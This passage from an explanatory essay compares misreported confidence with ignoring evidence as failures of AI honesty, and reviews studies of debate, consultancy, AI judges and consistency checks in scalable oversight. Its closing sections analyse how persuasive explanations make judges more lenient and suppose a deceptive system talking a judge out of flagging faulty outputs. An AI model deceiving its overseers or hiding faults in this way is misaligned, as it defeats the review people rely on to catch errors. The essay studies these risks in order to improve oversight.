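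One reply is that Helton requires only the ability to revise, which a model can have without always using it. Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed data much more often when codes replaced the gene names, so they could evidently follow the data, and their failures do not show that they had no beliefs. The constant model could also ignore one kind of test but respond to a biopsy. Helton's argument therefore applies to very few real cases of insensitivity, perhaps only those where no evidence in the input would change the model's output. Retraining could change even those models, but it would do so by giving them new mechanisms, and Helton's condition concerns the mechanisms a subject already has.

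One can also reject the second premise. Some people with Capgras syndrome are convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and nothing anyone shows them changes their minds. We would naturally describe this as an irrational belief that they ought to give up, even if they can't. Helton accepts that the argument excludes some states people usually call beliefs. Those who find the ordinary description more convincing than the second premise have good reason to reject the argument.

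The most practical reply is to define honesty as agreement between what a model reports and the estimate it acts on, whether or not that estimate meets a philosopher's definition of belief. The constant model's 10% guides its bets and decisions, so a user can be misled if the model reports 40%. Helton's supporters could answer that "I think the chance is 10%" would still misdescribe a fixed assumption, and that the constant model should instead say it assumes 10% whatever the test shows.

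Even if Helton is right, misreported confidence is no less serious. The model that overstates its confidence changes its estimate when the test result changes, so it meets Helton's condition and has a belief to misreport.

### What each account implies

The table applies the accounts to three models that have just seen a positive test. The mistaken model confuses the test's 90% sensitivity with the chance of illness, so it both believes and reports 90%.

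| Account of honesty | Constant (believes 10%, reports 10%) | Overstating (believes 50%, reports 90%) | Mistaken (believes 90%, reports 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report matches belief | Honest | Not honest | Honest |
| Report matches belief, with Helton's condition | No belief to report, if no evidence could change it | Not honest | Honest |
| Report is calibrated across all patients | Honest | Not honest | Not honest |
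| Anthropic's wider standard | Fails on use of evidence | Fails on stated confidence | Fails on use of evidence |

The best reason to think that misreported confidence matters more for honesty is that only the overstating model fails every standard. Calibration is the least satisfactory standard because it passes the constant model, which ignores the test, and fails the mistaken model, whose statements match its beliefs. Anthropic's standard is the most demanding and may be the most useful to someone who has to rely on a model. But it uses one word for both faults, so a developer trying to correct a model still has to find out which one it has.

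How bad either failure is also depends on its size. A model that reports 52% when its internal estimate is 50% has misstated its confidence, but ignoring a biopsy would be a much worse fault in a medical assistant. The constant model could avoid giving a false impression by reporting "10%, based on how common the disease is and not on the test". To do that, it would have to identify what its estimate depends on, and the 107 forecasts that changed without any change in the written reasoning suggest that models cannot always be relied on to report this.

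## Which failure matters more for scalable oversight?

When a model has to find faults in another system's work, ignoring the evidence is usually the worse failure, because its verdicts don't help reviewers find the faulty outputs. A model that only exaggerates its confidence can still rank the most doubtful outputs first. Misstated confidence matters more when a fixed threshold decides which outputs people review, or when someone has to combine the verdicts of several models.

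### What a judge does

Scalable oversight methods help weaker judges, human or AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers often use consultancy as a baseline for debate and pick the adviser's answer at random, so that the adviser is wrong half the time.

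A judge can also filter many outputs by estimating how likely each is to be faulty and escalating the most doubtful ones to a slower or more expensive reviewer. Developers can use a judge's verdicts as training rewards too, but then a judge that accepts bad answers trains the model to produce more of them.

### A budget of 180 reviews

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and people have time to review 180. A judge that ignores the content can only pick outputs blindly, so the reviewers will find about 18 faults. Another judge flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones, which is 90 of each. The reviewers can check all 180 and find 90 faults.

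The second judge's stated confidence does not affect which outputs are reviewed, as long as it is higher for flagged outputs than for the rest. Half of the flagged outputs are faulty, but reviewers would open the same 180 files whether the judge reported 51% or 99% for them. If it reported 95%, as in the patient example, its Brier score would be slightly worse than that of a judge that reported 10% for everything, but it would still lead reviewers to five times as many faults.

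The next comparison replaces the budget with a rule that people review any output with at least a 40% chance of being faulty. The table counts each review as a loss of 1 and each missed fault as a loss of 2.5. At a 40% chance, skipping the review has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the same as doing it. The last three judges flag the same outputs and differ only in what they report.

| Judge | Reported chance of a fault (flagged, others) | Faults found with 180 reviews | Reviews under the 40% rule | Cost under the 40% rule |
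|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores content | 10%, 10% | 18 | 0 | 250 |
| Correct | 50%, 1.2% | 90 | 180 | 205 |
| Understating | 30%, 1% | 90 | 0 | 250 |
| Alarmist | 90%, 45% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the 40% rule, the understating judge is as useless as the one that ignores content, because neither leads to any reviews. The alarmist judge is worse than both. Recalibration would fix the understating and alarmist judges but not the one that ignores content. Someone has to notice the problem first, though, and that is hard with the understating judge because, without reviews, there are no outcomes to compare with its reports. Reviewing 40 randomly chosen flagged outputs would reveal the error, since about 20 would be faulty, while reports of 30% imply 12.

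Calibration also matters when several judges send outputs to the same review queue. If one judge reports a 60% chance of a fault for outputs where the true chance is 20%, and another correctly reports 50% for its outputs, reviewers will start with the first judge's outputs even though the second judge's are more likely to be faulty.

### Human judges in debate and consultancy

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and confidence. In the study, 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o, now an old model, argued both sides of a claim in 448 sessions and only one side in another 448. The judges could ask questions over three rounds but could not read the sources. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after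 each session.

| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

A judge who always reported 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. The judges started slightly worse than that, ended slightly better after a debate, and ended much worse after a consultancy. Their accuracy hardly changed under consultancy, so their scores worsened mostly because their confidence tended to rise whether or not they were right. Under debate, their accuracy improved, so the Brier score does not show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

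Part of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning each person to a single condition. Its 507 human judges chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic airliners or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

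Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because judges who switched to guessing at random would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. When Carro and colleagues included judges who read a debate and then discussed it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

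The judges' confidence was exaggerated but useful. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, so they were overconfident by at least 10 points, but they were still right more often than the whole group. Someone who can get only a limited number of second opinions could therefore use them on the less confident judgments, without correcting the judges' stated confidence. However, only 27.6% of the judgments reached 85% confidence, so most would still be candidates for a second opinion.

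### AI judges

Reading debates did not consistently help the AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is uneven because the stronger AI judges were already right about 85% of the time and had less room to improve.

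Debate also made some AI judges more likely to keep their starting beliefs. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. This looks like a failure to use the opposing arguments, but the model may have been following its instruction to hold the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. Debate raised its accuracy with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%.

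Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at how AI judges respond to arguments. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline had no critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions:

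F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The review example shows why they used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. A judge that passes all 1,000 outputs and the judge that flags 180 are both 90% accurate, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.47 and 0.79. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic, in percentage points, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. Those shares are based mostly on samples of transcripts.

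| Debater and judge | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

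Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticism instead of summarising it. Their results support the first condition better than the second. Both conditions held in the top three pairs and failed in the other two, where even a careful judge could have learned little from the critic. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores also ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which they could have achieved by copying its verdicts.

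All of these judges gave only a verdict, so their calibration did not affect the results. Their gains came entirely from telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### Overseers who know what the AI answered

An overseer often knows the AI's answer before checking it, and may expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was usually right. When asked directly, the model got three of each person's four questions right. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

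Those who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Yet their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. (These scores appear to add the squared errors for both options, which doubles the usual figure. On the usual scale, someone who was right 69% of the time would score only 0.31 even if they were always certain.)

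The Brier score favoured deference because the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who gave the AI's answer a 75% chance on every question would have been perfectly calibrated and would never have caught a mistake. Their score on the doubled scale would have been 0.375, about the same as that of the people who read both arguments. A developer who chose between the two procedures by Brier score would have rejected the one that exposed more of the AI's errors.

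In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. The same happened in a later group who received $15 for each right answer. This rise in confidence in wrong answers resembles the entrenchment that the Martingale Score measures. Giving half of the participants research questions written by GPT-4 did not help. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers were about as accurate as the rest, at 73%.

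### A proof that relies on calibrated advisers

A theorem in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to make calibration the priority. Two AI advisers start with different answers, one of which is right. In each round they look for the source of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers. According to the theorem, this works better than debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are "reasonably calibrated".

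The key step bounds how often an adviser is wrong. Let p be its confidence in the answer it gives, which should be at least 50%, and let Z be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Define

β = average of (Z − p)²

Whenever the adviser is wrong, Z is 0 and p is at least 0.5, so the squared error is at least 0.25. The share of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed 4β. If both advisers have the same β, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 8β, so both are right with a probability of at least 1 − 8β. (The paper defines p as confidence in the right answer. An adviser certain of the wrong answer would then have a β of zero, so the bound would fail. It holds with confidence in the adviser's own answer, which is also what the experiments measured.)

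But β is a Brier score, which measures more than calibration. An adviser that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet its β is 0.25 and the bound guarantees nothing. Advisers with a β near zero have to be right nearly all the time, so the theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. These advisers also have to use their evidence well, since calibration without resolution would not give them a low β.

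The experiments could not test the bound properly. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 75%, "medium" to 50% and "low" to 25%, so no adviser could have a β below 0.0625. At that value, the bound guarantees only a 50% chance that both advisers are right.

The protocol worked better than debate. On hard questions where the advisers disagreed, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% when they read separate arguments from both advisers. Always following the stronger adviser in each pair would have given 64.6%. The advisers usually reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both advisers settle on a wrong answer, such a judge will almost never catch it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are generally honest, but an overseer may need to find out whether they are.

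### Checking a judge when nobody knows the answer

One argument for focusing on how models use evidence is that testers can check some aspects of it without labels. Measuring calibration requires labels, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where people may not know the right answers.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) shows how to find errors in such cases. The tester chooses inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody knows the result yet.

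The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting it evaluate eight times as many positions in each search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. In another test, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

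A failed check shows that the model made an error, but not which answer was wrong. Passing a check shows much less, since a judge that gives every output a 10% chance of being faulty passes every invariance test. It also passes a test like the one on bail, because its answer never moves in the wrong direction.

To catch a judge that ignores evidence, a tester has to make a change that should alter its answer, which requires knowing what evidence matters. This can be much easier than knowing the right answer. For example, someone who can't tell whether a long program is correct can delete a line it needs and check whether the judge's estimate of the chance of a fault goes up. But planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones a very capable system would make. And if the tester can't follow the system's reasoning, they may not know which step to change.

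Calibration still matters when labels are missing, but misstated confidence is harder to detect and repair because both steps need labels. Labels can often be obtained later or with a lot of work. Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, and experts can spend a week on a sample of outputs that a judge rated in seconds. These labels make it possible to check calibration, but only for outputs like those in the sample.

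### Is a responsive judge easier to mislead?

A judge that changes its mind in response to arguments can also be talked into mistakes. In 223 of the consultancy sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, the adviser argued against the judge's first answer. Among these judges, 62 of the 83 who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, but 71 of the 140 who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If they had all ignored the adviser and kept their first answers, 140 would have been right instead of 131.

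The prior odds that a judge was right were 140 to 83, or about 1.7. Judges switched 75% of the time when they were wrong and 51% of the time when they were right, so finding an adviser convincing had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, a convinced judge was still more likely to have been right than wrong, so being convinced didn't justify switching. Debate changes this by giving the judge the case for both answers, and judges' accuracy rose in that setting.

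Truth may not help an AI persuader much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders were significantly more successful when they argued for true claims, but AI persuaders were not. Across the paper's experiments with AI persuaders, false claims were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth.

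AI judges are also open to persuasion, but the effect may be closer to misstated confidence than to a loss of judgment. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation, with the image and answer unchanged, lowered the judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers.

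Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means that judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means that they accept answers more readily. The average rates give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both figures for each judge and also found a clear fall in c but no clear change in d′. The explanations made the judges more lenient but not noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

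If every answer came with an explanation and the judge gave graded ratings, a developer could compensate by setting a stricter bar. This would fail if a system explained only its wrong answers. The judges would then reject 29.7% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.20. Requiring an explanation for every answer would remove the advantage of explaining only the wrong ones.

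Some models resist persuasion better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

Adding judges does not necessarily help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when AI judges debate one another, the most forceful judge may persuade the others, or the group may fix on an early argument. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion moved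 the minority towards the truth.

A responsive judge can be deceived often and still be useful. In the review example, the judge flags 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones. If a deceptive system persuaded it not to flag 80 of the 90 faulty outputs it now catches, it would flag faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, 10%, and choosing outputs at random would work as well. If the system hid even more faults, the judge would direct reviewers away from faulty outputs, and a judge that ignored the content would be safer.
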